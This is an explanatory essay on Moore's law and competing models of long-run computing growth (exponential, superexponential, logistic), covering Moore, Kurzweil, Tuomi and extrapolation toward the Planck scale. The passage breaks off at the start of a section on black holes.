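# Does information technology grow faster than exponentially, and how far can Moore's law be extrapolated?

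## Moore's law and the shapes of growth

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. The law describes a manufacturing trend, not a law of nature. Transistor counts have kept roughly to that pace for more than fifty years, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

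A quantity that doubles at equal intervals grows exponentially, and most accounts of computing describe its progress that way. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six records of progress in storage, communication and calculation, five of which reach back into the nineteenth century, and concluded instead that the doubling times had been getting shorter. If that is right and the pattern continues, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time put future milestones too late, whereas if growth is levelling off, they put them too early. The choice of growth curve makes little difference over ten years, but it can determine the answer in a forecast that extends from present-day chips to the limits of physics.

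### What Moore wrote

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who in 1965 directed research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) examined how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more parts, but also raises the risk that a defect ruins the whole chip. The cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

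Moore had only five data points to extrapolate from, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the episode. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he had never expected the extrapolation to be precise, yet the chips of the next decade fell close to his line.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined where the growth had come from. Annual doubling between 1959, the year of Fairchild's first planar transistor, and 1975 amounts to a 65,000-fold increase. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these changes explain a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning that designers had squeezed unused space out of the chip. He thought cleverness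 could add another factor of four at most, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts almost as tightly as possible. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but expected the change to come five years later than it did. Charge-coupled memories failed as products because stray radiation erased stored bits, and the slope changed immediately.

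### One name, several measures

Moore's original law was about the number of components on a chip, but by 2006, as he remarked himself, people were applying his name to nearly any exponential change in technology. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, argues that even within the chip industry it was a series of laws that replaced each other. The 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. By the early 1980s people were applying the rule to memory chips, the densest on the market, and leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the trend line. Later popular versions had chip performance doubling every 18 months. This history is a good reason to distrust the claim that a single prediction has come true since 1965, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about transistor counts. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011),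 in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that the transistor counts of microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006.

People often use "Moore's law" to describe growth in four other measures. The most familiar is speed, the number of computations a machine performs per second. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) puts clerks, mechanical calculators and computers on one scale, where a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 has a computing power of one. Koomey and colleagues found that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. This agrees with the popular 18-month version of Moore's law, though they point out that Moore never stated it.

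Price-performance is the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It can improve while speed stands still, if the same machine gets cheaper.

Koomey and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per joule, doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. That period began with vacuum tubes, well before the first chip. Growth had slowed by 2015, when an article by Koomey and Naffziger, cited in AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*, put the doubling time at 2.5 years.

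The last measure is storage density, or bits per unit of volume. Nagy and colleagues used a series that runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, so most of it has nothing to do with transistors.

For some decades these measures rose together, partly because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. But they rose at different rates, and small differences in doubling time compound. Over thirty years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 33,000, while doubling every 1.5 years multiplies it by about a million.

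### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is the time a measure takes to double at its current rate of growth. A measure with a doubling time of two years grows 41 percent a year, and one with a doubling time of one year grows 100 percent a year.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth at any rate looks nearly flat for most of its history and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Constant growth then appears as a straight line, while an upward bend means the doubling time is shrinking and a downward bend means it is lengthening. The scale also makes very large increases look small. Moore drew his 1965 chart with one unit of height per doubling, and he later admitted that this made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand.

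Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the factors behind Moore's 1975 revision can be added up as doublings. The 20-fold growth in chip area contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16 doublings in 16 years. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 1.7 years. For simplicity, Moore treated cleverness as half of the total, which gave one doubling every two years.

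### Four curves

**Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time d. If a measure starts at y₀, then after t years it stands at

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

With y₀ = 1 and d = 2, the values at years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time shrinks as time passes. This can happen in more than one way. In a **double exponential**, the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

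y(t) = y₀ × 2^(A × (2^(t/s) − 1))

Here s is the time in which the growth rate doubles, and A sets the initial growth rate. With y₀ = 2 and A = 1, the values after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 periods of length s are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each the square of the one before. The values soon become enormous but remain finite at every date.

**Hyperbolic growth** has no such restraint. Its formula is

y(t) = y₀ × (T / (T − t))^k

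As t approaches T, the denominator goes to zero and the value to infinity. With y₀ = 1, k = 1 and T = 100 years, the measure reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75, 8 in year 87.5 and 16 in year 93.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit before year 100. Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity, which is a property of the formula rather than a predicted event. Nagy and colleagues, who fitted a version of this curve to their data, stress that performance cannot physically become infinite, so a trend of this form must break down before T. They also distinguish this kind of singularity from the "technological singularity" of futurist writing.

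An **S-curve** starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. The standard example is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

With y₀ = 1 and K = 100, the values at intervals of d are 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91. After three intervals the curve is still within 7 percent of pure doubling, and an observer at that point would have trouble detecting the ceiling.

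The same problem affects all four shapes. The table shows one example of each, with constants chosen so that every curve starts at 1 and reaches about 33,000 in year 30. The exponential has d = 2, the double exponential has A = 22 and s = 40, the hyperbola has k = 20 and T = 74, and the S-curve has K = 100,000 and d = 1.93.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
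| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 | 18 | 18 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 1,020 | 550 | 550 |
| 30 | 32,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 40 | 95,000 | 1.0 million | 4.2 million | 5.7 million |
| 50 | 99,800 | 34 million | 1.3 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 60 | 100,000 | 1.1 billion | 1.3 trillion | 290 trillion |

During the first thirty years, the highest and lowest curves are never much more than a factor of 2.4 apart. Real measurements scatter by about that much. Koomey and colleagues found that the best computers of a single year did two or three times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the worst. Thirty years later, the S-curve and the hyperbola differ by a factor of almost three billion, and in year 74 the hyperbola has no value.

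Nagy and colleagues fitted several growth curves to historical data. The curves lay close together over the years with observations but diverged widely beyond them. The researchers could reject the plain exponential, but could not tell which of the faster-growing forms was right.

### Extrapolating to a limit

If growth is exponential, the time it takes to reach some limit follows from a short formula:

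years to the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit / present value)

The base-two logarithm of the ratio between a target and the current level gives the number of doublings needed to reach the target. Moore forecast a rise from 60 components to 60,000, a factor of 1,000, and log₂(1,000) is very nearly 10. Ten doublings take ten years at one doubling a year, or twenty years at one every two years.

A forecast of when growth will reach a limit is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the limit itself. Doubling the doubling time doubles the wait, but raising the limit a thousandfold adds only ten doublings. A large error about a distant limit may therefore shift the forecast by only a couple of decades, while even a modest error about the doubling time stretches or shrinks the entire forecast.

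The formula also works only if the doubling time is constant. In the table above, the exponential takes 60 years to grow a billionfold, the double exponential about 50, and the hyperbola 48. The S-curve never grows that much.

Extrapolating a trend also doesn't show whether anyone would want, or be able, to build the result. In 1975 Moore noted that silicon wafers, the discs that are cut into chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips and should continue to do so. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, the industry was using 300-millimetre (about 12-inch) wafers.

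### From the transistor to the Planck length

The same calculation works for limits on size, with halvings in place of doublings. On a flat chip, halving the length and width of every part makes room for four times as many parts, so each halving of length doubles the density twice.

Manufacturers' names for their chips don't indicate the actual sizes of the parts. WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) reports that in the first "3-nanometre" process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, neighbouring transistor gates are 45 nanometres apart. (The gate is the electrode that switches the transistor, and a nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) TSMC's "2-nanometre" chips, which went into volume production in late 2025 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*, are named just as loosely. Laboratories have made some parts much smaller.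 Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes a working research transistor with a gate 6 nanometres long, about eleven times the width of the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

| Object | Approximate size in metres | Halvings below the 45 nm gate spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of gates on a "3 nm" chip | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gate of Intel's research transistor | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 |
| Silicon atom | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 |
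| Nucleus of a silicon atom | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 23 |
| Proton | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 25 |
| Planck length | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 91 |

The Planck length is √(ħG/c³), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the size of quantum effects, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Physicists expect quantum and gravitational effects both to be strong at about this scale, but they have no tested theory that covers the two together. About three quarters of the halvings needed to shrink a present-day chip's features to the Planck length would be at sizes smaller than an atomic nucleus. If everything were enlarged until the Planck length was as wide as a proton is now, a proton would be about 180 kilometres across.

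## Three views of the long-run curve: accelerating, steady or levelling off

Shrinking the gate spacing of a present-day chip to the Planck length would take about 91 halvings. How long those halvings would take depends on the shape of the growth curve, which people who have studied the historical data on computing disagree about. On a logarithmic scale, some see a line that bends upward, some a straight line, and some a line that is starting to flatten. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because they often measure different things and don't all mean the same thing by "exponential".

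### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known case for acceleration comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the price-performance of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, measured as calculations per second for $1,000 in constant dollars. On his logarithmic chart, the line curved upward. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In a talk published online by Edge as *The Intelligent Universe*, he said the doubling time had fallen to less than a year.

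The machines on the chart belong to five successive technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms. The first was the electromechanical tabulators used in the 1890 US census. Next came relay machines, such as a British code-breaking machine of the Second World War, and then vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. Computers built from separate transistors followed and were used in the first space launches. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology, integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Features have shrunk more slowly than that, and the gates on a "3 nm" chip are still 45 nanometres apart.

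Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, had already drawn a similar chart in *What Next?* (1999), the text of his Turing Award lecture. He calculated performance per dollar by multiplying operations per second by bits per operation and dividing by the price of the system over three years. He saw three periods of growth, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after 1985.

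The two histories agree less well than they seem to. From 1890 to 1960, Gray's rate gives ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, while the curve that Kurzweil fitted to his own data gives about 24, a gain of about 16 million times. Gray attributed the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent. Hardware alone would have doubled every 18 months, so the inclusion of software may account for a good deal of the last and most striking speed-up. Gray was cautious about the whole pattern, saying that progress seemed to be accelerating and that some people thought the acceleration would stop soon.

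Kurzweil had fewer doubts because he thought he knew the cause. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next one faster, and people invest more in computing as it gets cheaper. He regards both feedbacks as part of a law that governs evolution in general. He argues that the first cells took billions of years to develop, the new body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. By his account, the rate of technical progress now doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

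Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century is somewhat too high even on his own premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Smooth doubling yields about 14,800 years. Getting 20,000 requires applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The same shortcut explains why he fits the next hundred years of progress into 25 calendar years, when smooth doubling would need 30.

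The premise is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because nobody has a unit for the overall rate of progress. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether such trends can predict anything or just connect arbitrarily chosen points. This objection is strongest against the evolutionary timeline, where somebody has to decide which events count as milestones. Computing at least provides a number to plot, though somebody still has to choose which machines to include.

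### From feedback to a double exponential

Kurzweil turns the two feedbacks into equations. V is the price-performance of computing and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that price-performance is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to price-performance:

V = C₁ × W

dW/dt = C₂ × V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself has a constant doubling time, so better tools alone produce ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration has to come from the money. Let spending on computing, N, double every s years. If knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is N × V, then

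dW/dt = C₁C₂ × N₀ × 2^(t/s) × W

The growth rate of W is now C₁C₂N₀ × 2^(t/s), which doubles every s years, so knowledge and price-performance both follow a double exponential.

Kurzweil's assumptions lead to a double exponential, but the formula he printed contains an algebra mistake. He writes V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t) and calls it a double exponential, but multiplying out the exponents leaves a constant raised to the power of t², so the growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially.

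He also gives a curve with numbers in it, which he says matches the data for the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling times in this table follow from the slope of that curve.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
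| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 |

Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. His curve has $1,000 buying that much around 2023, and as much as ten billion brains around 2049. If the doubling time had instead stayed where the curve puts it in 2000, the dates would be about 2028 and 2068. So the acceleration is worth four or five years over a quarter of a century, and nearly twenty over half a century. (His projections from 2000 onward also count a simpler kind of calculation, of the sort that artificial neural networks perform, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. By his own estimate that is worth about six years.)

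The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the equations that are supposed to explain it. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, doubling every 57 years. In the equations the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. Instead, the business grew from a few census tabulators to an industry that Gray put at a trillion dollars a year. If knowledge had grown in proportion to the extra computing, the growth rate would have risen far faster than Kurzweil's chart shows. Presumably improvements also got harder to find, which the equations don't account for.

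Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the predicted growth. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) used the same two variables, scaled so that the constants drop out. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1, then V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers add all the knowledge, dW/dt = V, then V = −1/t, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t = 0.

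Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that total computing power V equals e^W, where W is knowledge, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. Under Kurzweil's assumption that V = W, growth is only exponential and does not reach infinity in a finite time. It does if V = W², which Moravec justified by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

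A review by Anders Sandberg (2009), *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the general rule. If knowledge X grows as

dX/dt = g × X^φ

then growth is exponential when φ is exactly 1, slower than exponential when φ is smaller, and hyperbolic when φ is larger. An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough, but it postpones the infinity. Starting from X = 1 and g = 1, the formula becomes infinite at time 1 if φ is 2, at time 10 if φ is 1.1, and at time 100 if φ is 1.01. Sandberg criticizes economists who pick their equations so as to rule out such growth. A hyperbola may describe the present and the near future accurately, he argues, even if something outside the model stops it later.

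Kurzweil's "Singularity" is the period in which progress becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. He says growth rates stay finite throughout, and he does not predict an infinite value.

### The case for a constant rate

In Moravec's simplest case, people do research at a steady pace and each discovery multiplies the effect of the others, so growth is exponential without any fine-tuning. For example, if one improvement doubles the number of circuits in a given chip area, another doubles the computation those circuits do, and a third halves the steps a program needs, the combined gain is a factor of eight. If engineers find such improvements at regular intervals, the doubling time is constant. Under Sandberg's rule, steady growth would be a coincidence because it requires φ to equal exactly 1, but that rule covers only the case in which existing knowledge drives the growth of new knowledge.

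Expectations may help keep the growth rate steady. Mollick describes how chip companies base their production goals on predictions from Moore's law, then treat the results as evidence for the law. A company aiming for a fixed doubling time has reason to speed up when it falls behind schedule, but little reason to pay to get far ahead.

The evidence for steady growth is that single exponentials fit so many technologies. Koh and Magee (2006) assembled series covering a century or more and described progress in information technology with constant annual rates. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended those series with newer processors and found that computation per inflation-adjusted dollar was still growing exponentially. Ten years earlier, the clock speed of processors, the number of cycles they run per second,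 had stopped rising exponentially, and chip makers had switched to putting several processing units, or cores, on one chip. Anyone who believes in a constant rate would expect this pattern, in which one way of improving computers fails and price-performance keeps improving at the same rate.

Muehlhauser and Rieber also cite a 2013 paper by Nagy and colleagues as evidence that exponential trends are surprisingly common in technology. This is compatible with the superexponential growth that Nagy and colleagues reported in 2011, because a single technology rarely lasts long enough for a gradual rise in its growth rate to show.

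### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

The standard objection to extrapolating exponential growth is that resources run out. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until food runs short. Gray's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which doubles every 20 minutes until something stops it. Kurzweil accepts this point for each single technology and says that Moore's law is an S-curve. But he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, so computing as a whole keeps growing.

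A short calculation shows when this works. Suppose that a new technology arrives every T years and that its ceiling is R times as high as the ceiling of the one before. Each follows a logistic curve with an initial doubling time d. Numbering the technologies by j, their total performance is

Y(t) = sum over all j of R^j / (1 + 2^(−(t − jT)/d))

Each term at time t + T is R times the previous term in the series at time t, so Y(t + T) = R × Y(t). On a logarithmic scale, the total therefore follows a straight line with a ripple that repeats every T years. Its long-run doubling time is T / log₂(R).

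If a new technology arrives every 15 years, each with a ceiling 100 times as high as the last, the total doubles every 2.3 years on average. If each technology starts out with a doubling time of 1.5 years, the total stays within about a quarter of that trend. This ripple is smaller than the usual spread between machines of the same year, so it would be invisible in real data. However, each new technology has to start out with a doubling time shorter than 2.3 years to keep the trend going.

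The line is straight because each new technology brings the same gain after the same wait. If the gains stay hundredfold but each wait is a fifth shorter than the last: 15 years, then 12, then 9.6, the average doubling time falls from 2.3 years to 1.8 and then 1.4, and the line bends upward. If the waits kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many technologies would arrive within 75 years, a finite-time singularity. If the technologies instead arrive every 15 years but bring gains of 100, 50 and 25 times, the doubling time lengthens from 2.3 years to 2.7 and then 3.2. S-curves can therefore add up to acceleration, steady growth or slowdown, depending on how large a gain each new technology brings and when it arrives.

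This weakens the objection and Kurzweil's reply about equally. Every technology has a ceiling, but it doesn't follow that computing as a whole will level off. New technologies have taken over when earlier ones reached their ceilings, but Kurzweil's five paradigms include only four such transitions, which are too few to establish a law that it will happen again.

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale within the integrated-circuit era. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that transistor density on Intel's chips had grown in six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years, then hardly grew for at least three. A tenfold rise in six years is a doubling every 1.8 years, but including a three-year pause makes it a doubling every 2.7 years. An observer who looked only at the period of rapid growth would therefore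 overestimate the long-run rate, and one who looked only at the pause might conclude that Moore's law was over.

Kurzweil also argues that an evolutionary process draws on two practically unlimited resources: the tools it has already built and the variety of its surroundings. Matter and energy do limit computation, but in his models this limit starts to matter only after the present century.

### The case for levelling off

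The argument for an eventual slowdown is very strong if the horizon is long enough. Even a civilization that spread at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, as Sandberg notes, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Growth that consumes matter or energy must therefore slow down at some point. For knowledge the conclusion is less certain. Sandberg suggests that there may be a finite number of useful facts about nature, which get harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge would then follow a logistic equation,

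dX/dt = r × (K − X) × X

where K is everything there is to know. The growth rate is r(K − X), so it falls steadily as X approaches the ceiling. Among the proponents of such a curve Sandberg lists the forecaster Theodore Modis. On this reading a "singularity" would be the middle of the S, where change is fastest, with deceleration after it.

A logistic curve that has fallen 10 percent below its initial exponential has already reached a tenth of its ceiling and can grow only another tenfold. Computing has often achieved a tenfold gain in less than a decade, so most of the remaining growth could be over before anyone was sure that the curve was bending. Someone who expects growth to level off can therefore accept that the record looks exponential and still expect that growth to end soon.

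Some technologies also show direct signs of slowing down. Muehlhauser and Rieber, citing a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, report that makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled chip capacity every three years for twenty years, a doubling time of 18 months. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply during the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about thirty years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a while and stayed comparatively flat afterwards. Because the floods were not a limit of the technology, the hard-disk case is little evidence of a ceiling, but it shows that even a long exponential trend can be interrupted.

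*Moore's Law, past and future* places the fastest growth for computing as a whole in the 1980s and 1990s. If that is correct, Gray, Moravec and Kurzweil all wrote at the end of this period, when an upward bend was easiest to see. A single logistic curve would also be the wrong model for the full record, because its growth rate can only fall and so cannot account for the earlier acceleration.

"Levelling off" covers two different forecasts. A logistic curve slows abruptly, with its growth rate falling from 90 percent to 10 percent of the initial value in 6.3 times the initial doubling time, or less than 13 years if that doubling time was two years. Growth with lengthening doubling times, as in the DRAM record, slows more gradually and need not have a ceiling. If the next doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10 percent longer than the last, ten doublings take 32 years instead of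 20, and thirty take about 330 years instead of 60. Such a trend would still look strong over a decade or two, but it would take centuries longer to reach any distant physical limit.

### Tuomi against Kurzweil

The sharpest dispute about these curves began with Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Tuomi argued that Moore's law had no end in sight because it "never was valid". He checked the popular versions of the law, including those about speed and price, against data.

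For transistor counts, he started with the list Intel published in support of the law, which ran from 2,250 transistors on the first microprocessor in 1971 to 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had, and doubling every two years would have given it 10 million more. His best single-exponential fit to the list predicted five million transistors too many for the Pentium II of 1997 and 7.5 million too few for the Pentium 4.

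Tuomi then plotted all of Intel's microprocessors up to the late 1990s instead of a selection. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months in the years after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The processors' speed ratings, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), took more than three years to double and did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982.

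He also showed how much freedom the person drawing the chart has. A 16-kilobit memory chip can be plotted at 1976, when it became available, or at 1983, when shipments peaked, and moving points by that much makes it possible to fit many different lines. The curve also depends on which transistors are counted. In 1998 Intel released a version of its Celeron processor with 19 million transistors, a few months after the original with 7.5 million. The extra transistors were memory, which Intel had moved onto the processor chip.

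Muehlhauser and Rieber quote Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi, which compares two computers. In 1967 Kurzweil had used a machine at MIT that ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, and he had recently bought one that ran at 1,000 MIPS for $2,000. He wrote that those machines could never have existed if Tuomi was right, and accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

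Tuomi had not said that growth was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber conclude that Tuomi and Kurzweil used the word "exponential" differently. Tuomi used it strictly, for a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. A series that doubles in 22 months in one decade and in 54 months in another is not exponential in this sense. Kurzweil used it loosely, for growth that multiplies a quantity many times over, and his example clearly shows such growth. If "several million dollars" means three million, price-performance had risen about six-million-fold in some 35 years, or one doubling every 19 months before any correction for inflation. But a comparison of two machines gives only an average rate, so it cannot show whether the doubling time was constant, shrinking or lengthening.

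Kurzweil and Tuomi agree that growth has not been strictly exponential, since neither found a constant doubling time. Tuomi saw doubling times lengthen for transistors on a chip, while Kurzweil saw them fall from three years to one for calculations per dollar. Both could be right because they used different measures.

Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law was never valid is too strong for transistor counts. A doubling every two years from 1971 predicts 52 million transistors for the Pentium 4, which had 42 million. Intel was therefore about seven months behind after 29 years. The claim that the doublings came at regular intervals does fail his test, and the 18-month version of the law fails it badly.

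The trend in the transistor counts of Intel's chips also depends on which years are compared. From the first microprocessor to the Pentium 4, the count doubled on average every 24 or 25 months, which looks like steady growth. Tuomi's three periods show a marked slowdown. From the Pentium II in 1997, with 7.5 million transistors, to the Pentium 4, the doubling time was less than 18 months, which could suggest an acceleration. If the slowdown is fitted with a logistic curve, the drop in the growth rate from one doubling in 22 months to one in 54 implies that the count had reached almost 60 percent of its ceiling. That would put the ceiling at fewer than 13 million transistors, but three years after the Pentium II, Intel was selling chips with 42 million.

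### Where the predictions differ

All three curves fit some stretch of the past, so a better way to test them is by what each rules out. Acceleration requires the doubling time of price-performance to keep falling after 2000. On Kurzweil's curve, it drops below one year well before 2025 and reaches eight months by 2050. Each new technology must also improve faster than the one it replaces. If the successor to transistors only matched their rate of improvement, computing would still advance enormously, but the law of accelerating returns would be wrong.

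If growth is steady, a change of technology, a recession or a flood may push the measure off its trend line for some years, but the doubling time should then return to its old value. In the stricter version of this view, the measure also returns to its original line, so an unusually slow decade should be followed by an unusually fast one.

If computing is levelling off, that recovery doesn't come. New technologies still appear, but they bring smaller gains than their predecessors or take longer to arrive, and the doubling time lengthens each time one technology replaces another, several times in a row. One slow decade in one kind of chip is not enough to show this, as the Pentium 4 demonstrated. The amount of computing a dollar buys would have to grow more slowly, whatever technology supplies it.

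## The case for extrapolating to the Planck scale

Kurzweil expected engineers to stack circuits in three dimensions once transistor features were a few atoms wide. A smaller group of authors expects technology to keep shrinking instead. They see the shrinking transistor as part of a longer trend in which people learn to work at ever smaller scales, and they don't think this trend has to end at the atom. If it does end at the size of a silicon atom, only about eight of the 91 halvings to the Planck length can happen.

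### The Barrow scale

People who speculate about extraterrestrial civilizations often rank them by energy use, on a scale the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A type I civilization uses roughly the energy available to a planet, type II that of a star and type III that of a galaxy. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. In *Black Holes* (2010), the philosopher Clément Vidal combined the two scales and gave each of Barrow's levels a length. The last column of the table below adds the number of times the length halves between one level and the next.

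| Level | What the civilization manipulates | Length in metres | Halvings from the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI | Objects of its own size | 1 | |
| BII | Genes | 10⁻⁷ | 23 |
| BIII | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ | 7 |
| BIV | Individual atoms | 10⁻¹¹ | 7 |
| BV | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ | 13 |
| BVI | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 |
| BΩ | The structure of space-time | 10⁻³⁵ | 56 |

The lengths are rough. A silicon atom is about twenty times wider than the figure for BIV, and nobody has measured a size for an electron or a quark. More important for an extrapolation, the steps are very uneven. The step from elementary particles to BΩ covers 17 powers of ten and almost half of all the halvings in the table, although the list shows it as a single step like the others. Physicists know of no structure in between that anyone could learn to manipulate.

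According to Vidal, Barrow put humanity at about BIV, just entering nanotechnology, but the level depends on what counts as manipulation. In 1989 physicists at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, which fits BIV well. Reactors split nuclei and accelerators smash protons together, so under a broad definition we could already be at BV or BVI. But Moore's law is about parts that factories make by the billion, and by that measure the industry is at a much lower level. The 45-nanometre gate spacing falls between the sizes of genes and molecules. More than three decades after the xenon atoms, nobody mass-produces chips atom by atom, so reaching a level once in a laboratory is weak evidence of when computers will be built from parts of that size.

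### Why progress might continue inward

Vidal gives several reasons to expect the inward trend to continue. Small things are easier and cheaper to make, test and control than large ones, and they take less energy. The speed of light isn't an obstacle either, since a signal takes years to reach even the nearest stars but less than a millionth of a billionth of a second to travel between two gates. There is also more room to shrink than to grow, because 35 powers of ten separate a metre from the Planck length and only 27 separate it from the width of the observable universe. Vidal concludes that this accelerating progress "has no reason to slow down until we reach the Planck scale".

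This is convincing as a comparison between nanotechnology and moving stars, but much less convincing as a comparison between building with atoms and building with something smaller. Wires, switches and memory cells are arrangements of atoms, and nobody knows how to make a stable, controllable arrangement of anything smaller that would do the same job. The claim that smaller is cheaper also fails for particle physics, the one activity that has gone far below the atomic scale. The first cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, fitted in the palm of a hand. The Large Hadron Collider, which probes far smaller distances, has a circumference of 27 kilometres, because confining anything to a smaller region below the atomic scale takes more energy.

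So Vidal has removed one possible obstacle, the speed of light, and shown that there is plenty of space, but neither is a reason to think there are no other obstacles.

### Black holes as a destination

Vidal also argues that black holes are so useful that any sufficiently advanced intelligence will be drawn to them, whatever route it takes.

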